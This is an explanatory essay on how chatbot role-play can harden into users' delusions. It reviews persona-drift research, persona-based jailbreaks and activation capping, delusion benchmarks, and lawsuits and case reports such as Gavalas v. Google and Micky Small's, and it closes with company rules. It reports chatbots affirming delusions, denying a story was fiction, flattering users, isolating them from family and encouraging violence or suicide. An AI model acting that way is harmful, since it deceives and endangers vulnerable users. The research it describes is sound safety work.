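To see when models leave the assistant end on their own, the team simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation and another model as the user. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing. All three drifted clearly from that persona in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

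Four kinds of message were associated with drift: emotional confessions, pressure on the model to reflect on itself, demands to describe its experiences, and requests for a particular author's voice. Practical questions and requests for edits had the opposite effect. Mara's saga resembles the writing sessions if she treats it as a manuscript and asks for a tighter second chapter. But if she sobs at the fall of the Citadel and asks the narrator whether it feels the flame too, the conversation includes most of the kinds of message associated with drift.

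The user's latest message affected where the model's next reply fell on the axis more than the model's previous position did, which complicates the idea that a model sinks steadily deeper into a part. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. In Mehta and colleagues' logs, by contrast, the chatbots' own earlier messages had the longest-lasting influence. The two findings may be compatible, because the first concerns which character is speaking and the second concerns whether a message endorses a delusion. A model could sound like a sober assistant again and still treat the Wardens as real. The earlier conversation also shapes the user's latest message.

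The drift can reverse. In one test, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice until the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions. Its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. A question about night-shift meals might similarly bring Mara's assistant back, at least for a while.

Distance from the assistant persona isn't harmful in itself. The team found only a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between that distance and harmful replies. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives worse advice.

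In the example closest to a delusion, a simulated user discusses AI consciousness with Qwen. Qwen hedges at first, but the user insists they can feel that something else is happening, and the activations move away from the assistant. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen answers, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". It also calls the user a pioneer and writes of one relative that "she can't see what you see", which is an example of affirmative narration's third mechanism.

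### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues replayed that conversation with a limit on how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping. At certain layers of the network, they applied the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. An activation at 7 stays the same, because 7 − 5 is 2 and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation at 3, the difference is −2, so the rule adds 2v to bring it up to 5. The team set τ at roughly the position of an average assistant reply.

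With the cap, Qwen hedged about its consciousness and stopped encouraging the user's theory. In two other replayed conversations, with users who were withdrawing from everyone else, the capped models still offered comfort but also suggested contact with other people.

The team also tried 1,100 prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers. Without the cap, these worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In the two models they capped, Qwen and Llama, the cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with almost no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These figures somewhat overstate the cap's benefits, because the researchers tried many settings and used these same scores to choose the best one.

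None of the four tests measures storytelling, the ability a user like Mara would miss first. The capped Qwen would still take on the broker's role, so it could presumably narrate something, but nobody has checked how well a capped model tells stories. A permanent cap would also apply in the same way whether Mara was playing or believed the story. All three models were fairly small, and none was a frontier model.

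### The same model in two places

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send text to a model directly. The public uses apps and websites, where companies add their own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested both, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or had a pseudo-scientific idea. For the chat product, research assistants pasted in every message by hand. Two people graded each reply for four bad behaviours, such as escalation and reinforcing a delusion, and four good ones, such as pushing back and referring the user to help.

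ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as in the chat product, where it also referred users to help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no simple correction can convert developer-interface results into what users encounter.

In the chat product, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 also mentioned outside help more often as a conversation went on, while ChatGPT-4o mentioned it mainly at the start. A user who keeps escalating needs it more at the end. ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per reply.

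One exchange shows that labeling a document as fiction may not stop it from being treated as real. While discussing a vaccine conspiracy, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo, "just as a thought experiment". Within a few messages, it described the memo as looking like a real internal leak and suggested adding it to the evidence in the user's case file.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5, obtained through the developer interface, with the Spiral-Bench benchmark's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. Bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. The exact ratios mean little because there were so few conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately with each other. Still, any statement about how "ChatGPT" handles a story should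 give a date and an interface. The audit also used temporary chats, which have no memory, so it didn't test one of the likelier ways for a story to persist.

### Newer models

Newer models do better on average, but long contexts still affect them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals and had newer models write the next reply after each excerpt. The table gives the share of replies that showed one of four delusion-related behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion.

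| Who wrote the reply | Delusion-related |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The first figure is high partly because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the retested GPT-4o, and the improvement is still large. But newer and larger models weren't consistently better across the companies. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed more attachment to users than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

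The main test used excerpts of up to 20 messages. When Moore and colleagues added more of the original conversation before the excerpts, GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-related replies rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 additional messages. This held even after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown such behaviour, so length itself seems to matter. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy, which is some evidence that continuing a story and flattering a user are separate problems. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

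Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference. The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5, suggests why. The model often justified a reply by classifying the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim real sentience, but that inside the story the user's love made it "alive". As in the mismatch between Mara and her narrator, the model was treating the conversation as fiction, while the person who originally wrote those messages had been living through a delusion.

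The excerpts contain another chatbot's replies, so the test shows how a model behaves once a story is well under way, a point it might never have reached by itself. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) started from the beginning, sending 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user who slid from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never stopped taking the ideas at face value. Over the month they followed the user's mood by explaining less and comforting more, but they never described what was happening as a possible illness. The three Claude 4.5 models raised that possibility within six days.

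Nine of the 15 models eventually began describing the user's state in clinical terms, and judging by the day counts, all nine continued until the end. Precedent may work in this direction too, with a model's early sober replies making later ones more likely. The script also got steadily more alarming, which would make sober replies more likely as well. The user's messages never changed in response to what a model wrote.

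Research on long programming sessions suggests that a well-placed reminder may do more than a shorter context to stop a model from continuing a user's story. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and reports that compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, did not reliably undo persona drift. A single reminder, called an anchor message, largely restored the assistant's usual manner. This evidence is indirect, because the sessions did not involve users who framed their lives as epic stories, and a change in an assistant's manner is a smaller change than taking up a user's plot.

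## Cases in which a story with a chatbot became a belief

In August 2025, Jonathan Gavalas asked Google's Gemini whether the two of them were role-playing. Gemini told him no, according to the lawsuit his father later filed. Gavalas regarded the chatbot as his wife, and he twice drove to a storage facility near Miami's airport to find a body for it. By the start of October, he had died by suicide at 36.

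Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. If so, Gemini was playing along, and it matters a good deal whether Gavalas also saw them as role-play.

### Gavalas v. Google

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. Most of what the public knows comes from his complaint, which includes no full transcripts, as the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* points out. The chat logs he had found on his son's computer filled about 2,000 printed pages. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) also draws on transcripts that The Wall Street Journal reviewed.

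Jonathan Gavalas was evidently under strain before he talked to Gemini about anything personal. According to court files cited in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), prosecutors charged him with domestic violence in January 2025, after his wife asked for a divorce, and he pleaded not guilty. Later that year the couple stopped paying their mortgage. His father says Gavalas had no known mental health problems.

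He started using Gemini in August for shopping advice, travel plans and help with writing. Early in the transcripts, he told it about the trouble in his marriage, and it responded with sympathy. On 12 August he tried the voice mode and told it, "You're way too real." Within three days, Gemini had gained the ability to remember past conversations, and he had upgraded to a plan that cost $250 a month.

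According to the complaint, the chatbot then adopted a persona he hadn't asked for. Jargon reports that he named it Xia, so he had some part in creating the character even if the chatbot started it. By September, Gemini was calling him its husband and "my king".

The plot his father describes has most of the parts of an epic. Gemini allegedly convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence and that he was "chosen to lead a war" to free it, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. It called Google's chief executive "the architect of your pain" and said that federal agents were watching. When Gavalas sent a photo of a car's number plate, it claimed to trace the plate and told him that the agents had followed him home. It also told him that his own father was a foreign intelligence asset, which is a clear example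 of Roine, Refsum and Rettberg's third mechanism, in which the plot isolates the user.

The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), calls what came next a "four-day descent". On 29 September, Gemini allegedly sent Gavalas to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, and to destroy the truck and any witnesses. He went armed with knives, but no truck came. Two days later, Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code. When the code didn't work, Gemini said the mission had been compromised and told him to withdraw.

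Gavalas's father says that on 2 October Gemini presented death as the only way left for Gavalas and the chatbot to be together, and encouraged Gavalas when he said he was frightened. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Jargon found a couple of referrals in the final conversation, and a message from earlier that day urging him on.

According to the complaint, his account drew 38 "sensitive query" flags in five weeks, and Google never restricted the account. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said it wasn't clear whether human reviewers at Google ever saw the most alarming conversations.

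As of April 2026, no court had tested any of the allegations. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, Google had not yet filed an answer or a motion, and the court had scheduled the first case management conference for 2 June.

### Whether Gavalas was playing

Both sides could be telling the truth about the role-play, although they appear to contradict each other. The complaint quotes Gemini's reply to Gavalas in August: "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No." Gemini allegedly added that his question was a "classic dissociation response". In the transcripts that Jargon describes, Gemini also reminded him several times that it was a large language model engaged in fictitious role-play, but the scenario resumed each time. Gemini sometimes tried to end the conversation.

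So Gemini seems to have told him both things on different days. But Google's description covers only Gemini's side of the exchange, and Gavalas may have taken the same words as fact, like the Mara who believes.

The evidence of what Gavalas believed is mostly his conduct. In late September he abruptly quit the family business, where he had risen to executive vice president. He also went where Gemini sent him, including to Miami, where he brought knives to stop a truck. The drive alone doesn't prove much, since players of alternate reality games also follow clues to real places. But few players would bring knives to stop a truck, and unlike Gavalas, they have other players to ask.

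His question in August suggests that he was still unsure. It was probably the best chance anyone had to remind him that the story was fiction, because he was asking about exactly that. If the complaint quotes the reply fairly, Gemini denied that the story was fiction and gave him a reason to distrust his own doubt.

That may have weakened the later reminders. Gavalas reportedly believed that Google was holding Xia captive, and in such a story a captive who says "I am only a language model" is saying what her captors want to hear. Brosnahan and Lipińska predicted something similar, arguing that a chatbot's disclaimers can sound like words a friend was ordered to say. It is unknown whether Gavalas heard the reminders that way.

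What went wrong depends on who restarted the scenario after each reminder, which Jargon doesn't report. If Gavalas did, Gemini left the story and then resumed it when asked, so the model needs to be able to decline. If Gemini did, it treated the reminder as a brief interruption in a story that continued by default, so the model needs to wait to be asked before resuming.

Events contradicted Gavalas's story at least twice, when the truck didn't arrive and when the door code failed. Max, the patient who thought he was in the SAS, became a bit less convinced when the police didn't come for him. But Max had to explain the failure to himself, while the chatbot gave Gavalas an explanation at once. The addresses in Gavalas's story were also real. Edelson says that if there had been no building, that "could have tipped him off".

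### Micky Small

Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in southern California, had been using ChatGPT to outline scripts. Bond (2026) reports in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* that in the spring of 2025, during ordinary work on her writing, ChatGPT told her, "I have been with you through lifetimes, I am your scribe."

Small thought this was crazy, but the chatbot, which called itself Solara, insisted. It told her that she was 42,000 years old, that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives, and that the two had owned a feminist bookstore together in 1949. Small was soon talking to it for more than ten hours a day.

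She insists that she did not prompt role-play, and she says she repeatedly asked the chatbot whether what it said was real, and it never retracted its claims. She believes in past lives and has long been interested in New Age ideas, which she may well have mentioned to it. A model can also start telling a story without being asked. If the context contains a screenwriter's scenes and dialogue, a mysterious character with a message is a fairly likely continuation, although NPR's report doesn't establish what was in the conversation before Solara appeared.

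ChatGPT then made a prediction that Small could check. It said her soulmate would be waiting on a bench at a nature reserve near Santa Barbara on 27 April, just before sunset. She visited the reserve beforehand and couldn't find the bench, so the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile up the road. On the day, she waited there in a black dress and thigh-high boots until half an hour after sunset, but nobody came.

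When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the character and told her that if it had led her to believe something would happen in real life, "that's actually not true. I'm sorry for that". She sat in her car and sobbed. ChatGPT then switched back to Solara and said that her soulmate hadn't been ready.

ChatGPT had stepped out of the story, corrected the false claim and apologised, which is roughly what a careful designer might ask for. But it did this only after the harm, and the correction lasted a few messages at most. Small went to a second meeting, at a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May at 3:14 p.m., and again nobody came. When she confronted the chatbot, it answered, "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice." Even this confession reads like a scene from a film, but Small stopped believing the story after the second failed meeting.

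Small recovered without going to hospital, has a therapist, and now helps moderate an online forum where hundreds of people discuss similar experiences. She still uses chatbots. ChatGPT didn't stay in what she calls "assistant mode", so she now makes a chatbot return to it when she feels herself being drawn in.

Like Gavalas, she asked whether the story was real and allegedly got the wrong answer. In both conversations, the model later left the story, but the story came back. As far as the reports show, neither of them had proposed a game. They would not have thought to make the agreement at the start that would help the Mara who plays, because nobody had suggested there was anything to agree on.

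### A Danish student and the Herd

In the spring of 2025, a Danish man in his twenties became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called the Herd. He believed that it came from a force as old as the universe, and that it would protect Europe from the new American tariffs because he had found a way to predict the stock market. His psychiatrist read the complete log of his chats and co-wrote a report on the case, published in August 2026.

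He had been using ChatGPT for everyday tasks and, intensively, for his master's thesis, not for a game or a story. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that the chatbot knew him. The Herd developed over about four weeks of increasingly intense conversation, in which ChatGPT connected his thoughts to events in the news. ChatGPT also urged him to keep his ideas from people who wouldn't understand them.

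He compared himself to Winston Churchill, wrote to several politicians, and spent two days walking around the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He kept talking to ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs.

The doctors eventually diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He left hospital on the fifth day and never took the antipsychotic they prescribed. Seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time.

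The case matters for the question of cause because many of the usual explanations are missing. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. He took no drugs apart from some alcohol, and a smartwatch showed that he generally slept for about eight hours. A 26-year-old American woman, whose case appeared in late 2025, believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. By contrast, she had depression, took a stimulant for ADHD, and had gone without sleep before both of her episodes, while Shah and Morrin's patient had taken four drugs.

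The student is certain that none of it would have happened without ChatGPT, and the report draws the same conclusion. That may be right, but the case can't establish it. He was under considerable stress, with a thesis to finish, a relative dying, both parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury that kept him from exercising. First manic episodes also happen to people in their twenties who have never used a chatbot.

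The timing doesn't establish whether the conversations caused the mania either. His family noticed a marked change in him about a month after he uploaded the diary and eight weeks before he went to hospital. One would expect that order if the conversations set off the mania, but also if the mania was already beginning, since a person with racing thoughts and a new sense of importance might well upload 200 pages of diary and stay up talking about them. His quick recovery is little help, because manic episodes end, and he was still using ChatGPT when his symptoms started to fade.

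The more useful detail for assistant designers is that this user brought ChatGPT a diary and did not frame his life as an epic, with himself as the hero, until the chatbot helped him do it.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

In the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, by contrast, the heroic mission came before the chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, who was 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the massacre that British troops committed at Amritsar in 1919.

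In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he described his plan. In a video he recorded, he called himself a Sith, one of the villains of *Star Wars*, and said his new name was Darth Jones.

Out of context, "I'm an assassin" from a young man with a *Star Wars* name looks far more like a game than "the last Warden, carrying the flame to the Citadel" does. If he had been playing, an approving reply would have been ordinary narration. The closest thing to a warning sign was that his target was a real person with a real address.

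A judge sentenced Chail in October 2023 to nine years in custody, which he was to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic but found that he had formed and acted on homicidal thoughts before that. Chail had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family before he created Sarai. Sarai was at most what Flathers, Roux and Torous call an amplifier. It may have strengthened his resolve when a friend would have been appalled, but nobody can say whether he would have turned back without it.

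Replika in 2021 was also a much cruder system than the ones Gavalas and Small used. Chail already had an elaborate world of his own, so the chatbot only had to respond with approval.

### Nineteen people's logs

Cases like these become public because somebody died, went to court or talked to a reporter. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations themselves, collecting 391,562 messages from 19 people. Mehta and colleagues used the same group's logs to model influence between user and chatbot.

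The researchers recruited participants through a survey on how chatbots might cause unintended harm, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, which supports people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally. All 19 logs showed signs of delusion because the researchers excluded those that didn't. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed AI sentience. Four came to believe they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One participant died by suicide.

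The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. A language model labelled the messages, as in Mehta and colleagues' study, so the exact figure is uncertain. The category also includes more than destiny and prophecy. In one example, a chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

This high rate has no comparison group, so nobody knows how often the same chatbots flattered people who came to no harm. In Mara's game, a narrator who called her the last Warden in every reply would score close to 100% while narrating well. The rate is more worrying for users who had asked about physics or their careers, because the praise they got was not part of a story.

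Conversations also tended to continue for longer after messages that ascribed grand significance. Moore and colleagues found an even stronger association for declarations of romantic interest, after which conversations ran more than twice as long. The praise may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted more praise. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

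Three people also account for 57% of all the messages, and one of them for 31%, so a percentage calculated over all messages mostly describes those three people.

#### Logs that began in fiction

The summaries that Moore and colleagues give for each participant show how the conversations started. Three of the 19 began with fiction.

| How it began | What it became |
|---|---|
| Talk about science fiction | The user came to think they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them |
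| Writing a screenplay | The user grew attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play it, and fell in love after it wrote love letters |
| Writing stories about cosmology | The user developed a new form of mysticism, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and came to identify it with a being from the texts |

The first case is the closest to the Mara who believes. The user told the chatbot that "my powers are limited here", which would fit in a game. But the user also talked of no longer paying the company that kept the chatbot "enslaved", and stopping payment would have had consequences outside any game.

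The other two cases ended more in a belief about the chatbot, or a feeling for it, than in a belief that the user was a hero. Falling in love with a character isn't a delusion in itself, and the summary of the screenplay log doesn't indicate that the user thought the character existed. But Moore and colleagues report that one participant began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

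In other logs, role-play began later. One user began by asking for career advice and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another moved from physics and mental health to founding a church, then wrote at length in the voice of a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. This second user's unusual ideas apparently came before the writing in character, so the writing may have expressed them more than it caused them.

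Three out of 19 is 16%, but this doesn't show how dangerous fiction is, because nobody has measured what share of all heavy chatbot users start with fiction. If that share were 2%, fiction would be about eight times as common among these cases as among heavy users in general, and it would look like a serious risk factor. If the share were 30%, fiction would be about half as common among the cases, and it might even look protective. The sample was also far from random, and even a random sample of 19 would leave the 16% extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 40%.

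Sixteen of the 19 cases in the logs started from something other than fiction, such as inventions, philosophy or personal troubles. An assistant that refused every epic story would not have prevented most of these cases, and it would have spoiled the story for many people who were only playing.

#### Violence

Chatbots have reportedly built violence into plots other than the missions in the Gavalas complaint. Participants in the logs expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, each of which Moore and colleagues checked by hand. The chatbots discouraged violence in about a sixth of these cases and encouraged it in a third.

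One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and that if he still wanted to burn them afterwards, he should do it with her beside him, "as retribution incarnate". The reply would work as dialogue in a revenge fantasy. Postponing the violence might have been a clumsy attempt to calm him, but the reply also made violence the next step in the story. The 82 messages came from a very small number of people in severe crises, so the proportions are weak evidence of how chatbots respond to threats in general.

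### How common it is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be around 560,000 people.

OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% represents a lot of people, but it is better evidence of how many people in crisis an assistant will encounter than of how many it harms. The World Health Organization puts the prevalence of schizophrenia alone at about one person in 300, or 0.33%. With so many users, some will be having an episode every week whatever the chatbot does. OpenAI's figure is lower than the schizophrenia rate, probably because most people with a psychotic illness aren't in crisis in any given week, don't mention it to a chatbot, or don't use one.

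Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for harm more directly in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Among other things, they measured the potential for "reality distortion", in which an interaction leaves the user with less accurate beliefs about the world. They found severe potential for this in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Typical examples included a chatbot using emphatic, flattering language to validate a story of persecution or a grandiose identity, which is close to what happened to the Danish student.

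One in 1,300 is about 0.08%, which is nearly the same as OpenAI's figure, but only by coincidence. OpenAI counted people in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and one person can have many. The word "potential" matters too, because the researchers judged what a conversation might do to somebody's beliefs and couldn't follow users afterwards to see what they believed. An automated classifier might also label enthusiastic narration as validation, for the same reason that Mara's sentence is ambiguous to her assistant.

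Hospital records come closer to an actual diagnosis. In the study of patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which found AI-related psychosis to be rare, 61% of the cases were first episodes. One would expect fewer first episodes if chatbots only worsened long-standing illnesses. The figure therefore somewhat supports the idea that chatbots can be catalysts, as the Danish psychiatrists believe of their patient.

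The share of first episodes among these cases also has more ordinary explanations. First episodes usually come in early adulthood, and young adults use chatbots a lot. Someone falling ill for the first time may turn to a chatbot because they have no diagnosis or psychiatrist and don't know what is happening to them. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from a new patient, so they may be more likely to record chatbot use.

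Records of this kind can only include what a doctor thought worth asking about. The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the emergency department, but nobody followed it up. Its role came to light about six months after his discharge, because he read a newspaper article about such cases and contacted the journalist. Before then, a search of his hospital notes might have found only one passing mention. Moore and colleagues cite another review of psychiatric case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That review would have missed patients like him if their notes didn't mention the chatbot.

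The public cases are selected differently. Edelson's firm represents the Gavalas family and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also represents the heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate's complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated the son's paranoid belief that she was a threat to him (Edelson PC, 2026). Lawyers take cases with grave harm and a company to sue, journalists look for cases with transcripts, and support groups hear from people who have realised that something went wrong. People who still believe in the story are unlikely to contact any of them, as are people who finished a saga, enjoyed it and forgot about it.

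These cases can't show how likely a heroic story is to become a belief, or whether people like Small or the Danish student would have become unwell anyway. They are better evidence of what a chatbot can do once a user has started to believe. A few well-documented conversations are enough to show that a model can step out of a story and go straight back in, or explain away the fact that no one was at the beach.

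Moore and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time. These would need to include people who play out a story with a chatbot and then return to their ordinary lives, because they don't appear in lawsuits, support groups or hospital records.

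## What companies and laws require of assistants in role-play

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for how their chatbots should behave, and all of them allow a chatbot to narrate Mara's saga. The rules differ on what should make it stop. Some depend on what is in the story, some on whether the user believes it, and some on how the user is doing.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, gives every rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025, version of 27 October). Nobody can override a root rule. A user can override a user-level rule by explicitly asking, and can override a guideline with just a hint, so a model asked to play a realistic pirate will swear a little.

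OpenAI lets users authorize role-play. When a user asks for it, the assistant should comply "without attempting to impose an objective point of view". It may also say untrue things where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", such as in creative writing and role-playing. If Mara is playing, the narrator can therefore tell her that the flame chose her.

OpenAI's rule on delusions and mania is at the root level, in the same section as its rule on self-harm. The assistant should affirm the user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress, and should try to recognise signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI illustrates the rule with invented users.

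- One user calmly reports that newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply finds this interesting, mentions that minds can see patterns in coincidences, and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related.
- Another user says the same thing, is getting stressed, and wants to know why the newscasters might be targeting them. Here the approved reply suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives a crisis line. OpenAI marks the gentler reply down in this case because it ignores the distress.
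- A third user has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. The assistant should suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and it should not look up flights.

If Mara sees a coded warning in her manager's email, she is much like the calm user. Following OpenAI's example, the assistant might ask whether the other new nurses got the same email. If she has also been awake for two nights preparing to carry the flame, the Iceland example fits better. Her wish for the narrator to stay in character makes no difference, because a root rule outranks a user's request.

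The approved reply to the calm user is a bit soft, though. It begins by granting that the user seems to have noticed "a strong link" between their thoughts and the broadcasts. Mara could take a similar sentence about the email as partial agreement.

When Mara is speaking in metaphor, the rule against sycophancy matters more. OpenAI wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board", not a sponge that "doles out praise". A related rule is that the assistant's optimism should be realistic. In OpenAI's example of a bad reply, the assistant tells someone who struggles to draw faces that they are probably better than they think. Promising Mara that she will be a brilliant nurse would presumably break the rule too.

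The sycophancy rule is at the user level, which means users can turn it off. Someone playing a hero can therefore ask for as much praise of her character as she likes. So can someone who believes she is the hero, but she can't turn off the rule on delusions. These levels of authority work well here, as long as the assistant knows whether the user is playing or believes the story.

#### When a game stops being one

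OpenAI's examples of delusion all involve users who make plain claims about the world. None of them began with a story, unlike three of the logs in Moore and colleagues' study. The permission for role-play depends on what a reasonable user would expect, whereas the rule on delusions depends on what the particular user believes. Neither fits a user who is gradually coming to believe the story.

OpenAI's rule about old instructions makes this harder, because an instruction stays in force until a later one replaces it. If the assistant can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering cues such as the time between messages. This makes sense for most tasks, since users don't want to repeat their formatting preferences every few minutes. But suppose Mara has been playing for an hour and types, "What did the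 ward manager mean by that email?" Under this rule, the assistant would lean toward answering as the narrator, though it would be safer to assume she is asking about the real email.

When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the context window, the software keeps the newest and most relevant parts and drops the rest, and the user may not know what was dropped. If Mara and the assistant agreed at the start that the saga was a game, that agreement is in the oldest part of the conversation and may be dropped.

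Another helpful rule is that the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority and should not affect how it interprets higher-level rules. In principle, playing the keeper of the gate for forty replies gives the assistant no reason to continue. This is the right rule for the pattern Mehta and colleagues found, in which chatbots built on their own earlier endorsements of a delusion, but a model trained to continue text may not follow it reliably.

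OpenAI's root rule on "real-world ties" applies to all three Maras. The assistant may not take part in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. In OpenAI's example, a user who feels misunderstood considers dropping all their friends, and a bad reply encourages them to focus on what they have with the chatbot. A narrator who told Mara that her real cousin will never see the flame would do something similar, even in a game. The rule depends on her wellbeing, so the assistant can apply it without first working out what she believes.

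#### Later changes and teenagers

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. "I am the last Warden" is a false premise if Mara believes it but an acceptable one if she is playing, so applying this guidance also requires working out whether she believes it.

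The other changes mostly concern teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk with teenagers, do nothing to make them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. It also shouldn't call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

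These rules depend on the content and the user's age. A 16-year-old who plays the Warden might lose the bloodier parts of the siege and any gatekeeper who says he has missed her, even if she fully understands that it is a game. OpenAI gives people the teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, so an adult whom the system misjudges could lose the same parts of the story.

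### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about Claude's values and behaviour. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying. That would include the saga Mara asked for. It fits Micky Small's case less well because, by her account, she had not set up any role-play when ChatGPT said it had known her through lifetimes.

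*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know" whether they are talking to a human or an AI. The rule holds even when Claude is playing another AI character. Because of the word "sincerely", it depends on what the user is thinking. Mara, playing the Warden in a saga, might ask the gatekeeper whether he is a living man as part of the story, or because she has begun to wonder.

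The rule also covers only questions about whether the user is talking to an AI. If Mara believes the story, she may know that she is using software and still want to know whether the Wardens exist. Claude's general duty of honesty should cover that question if she asks it sincerely, but Claude would again have to judge whether she was sincere.

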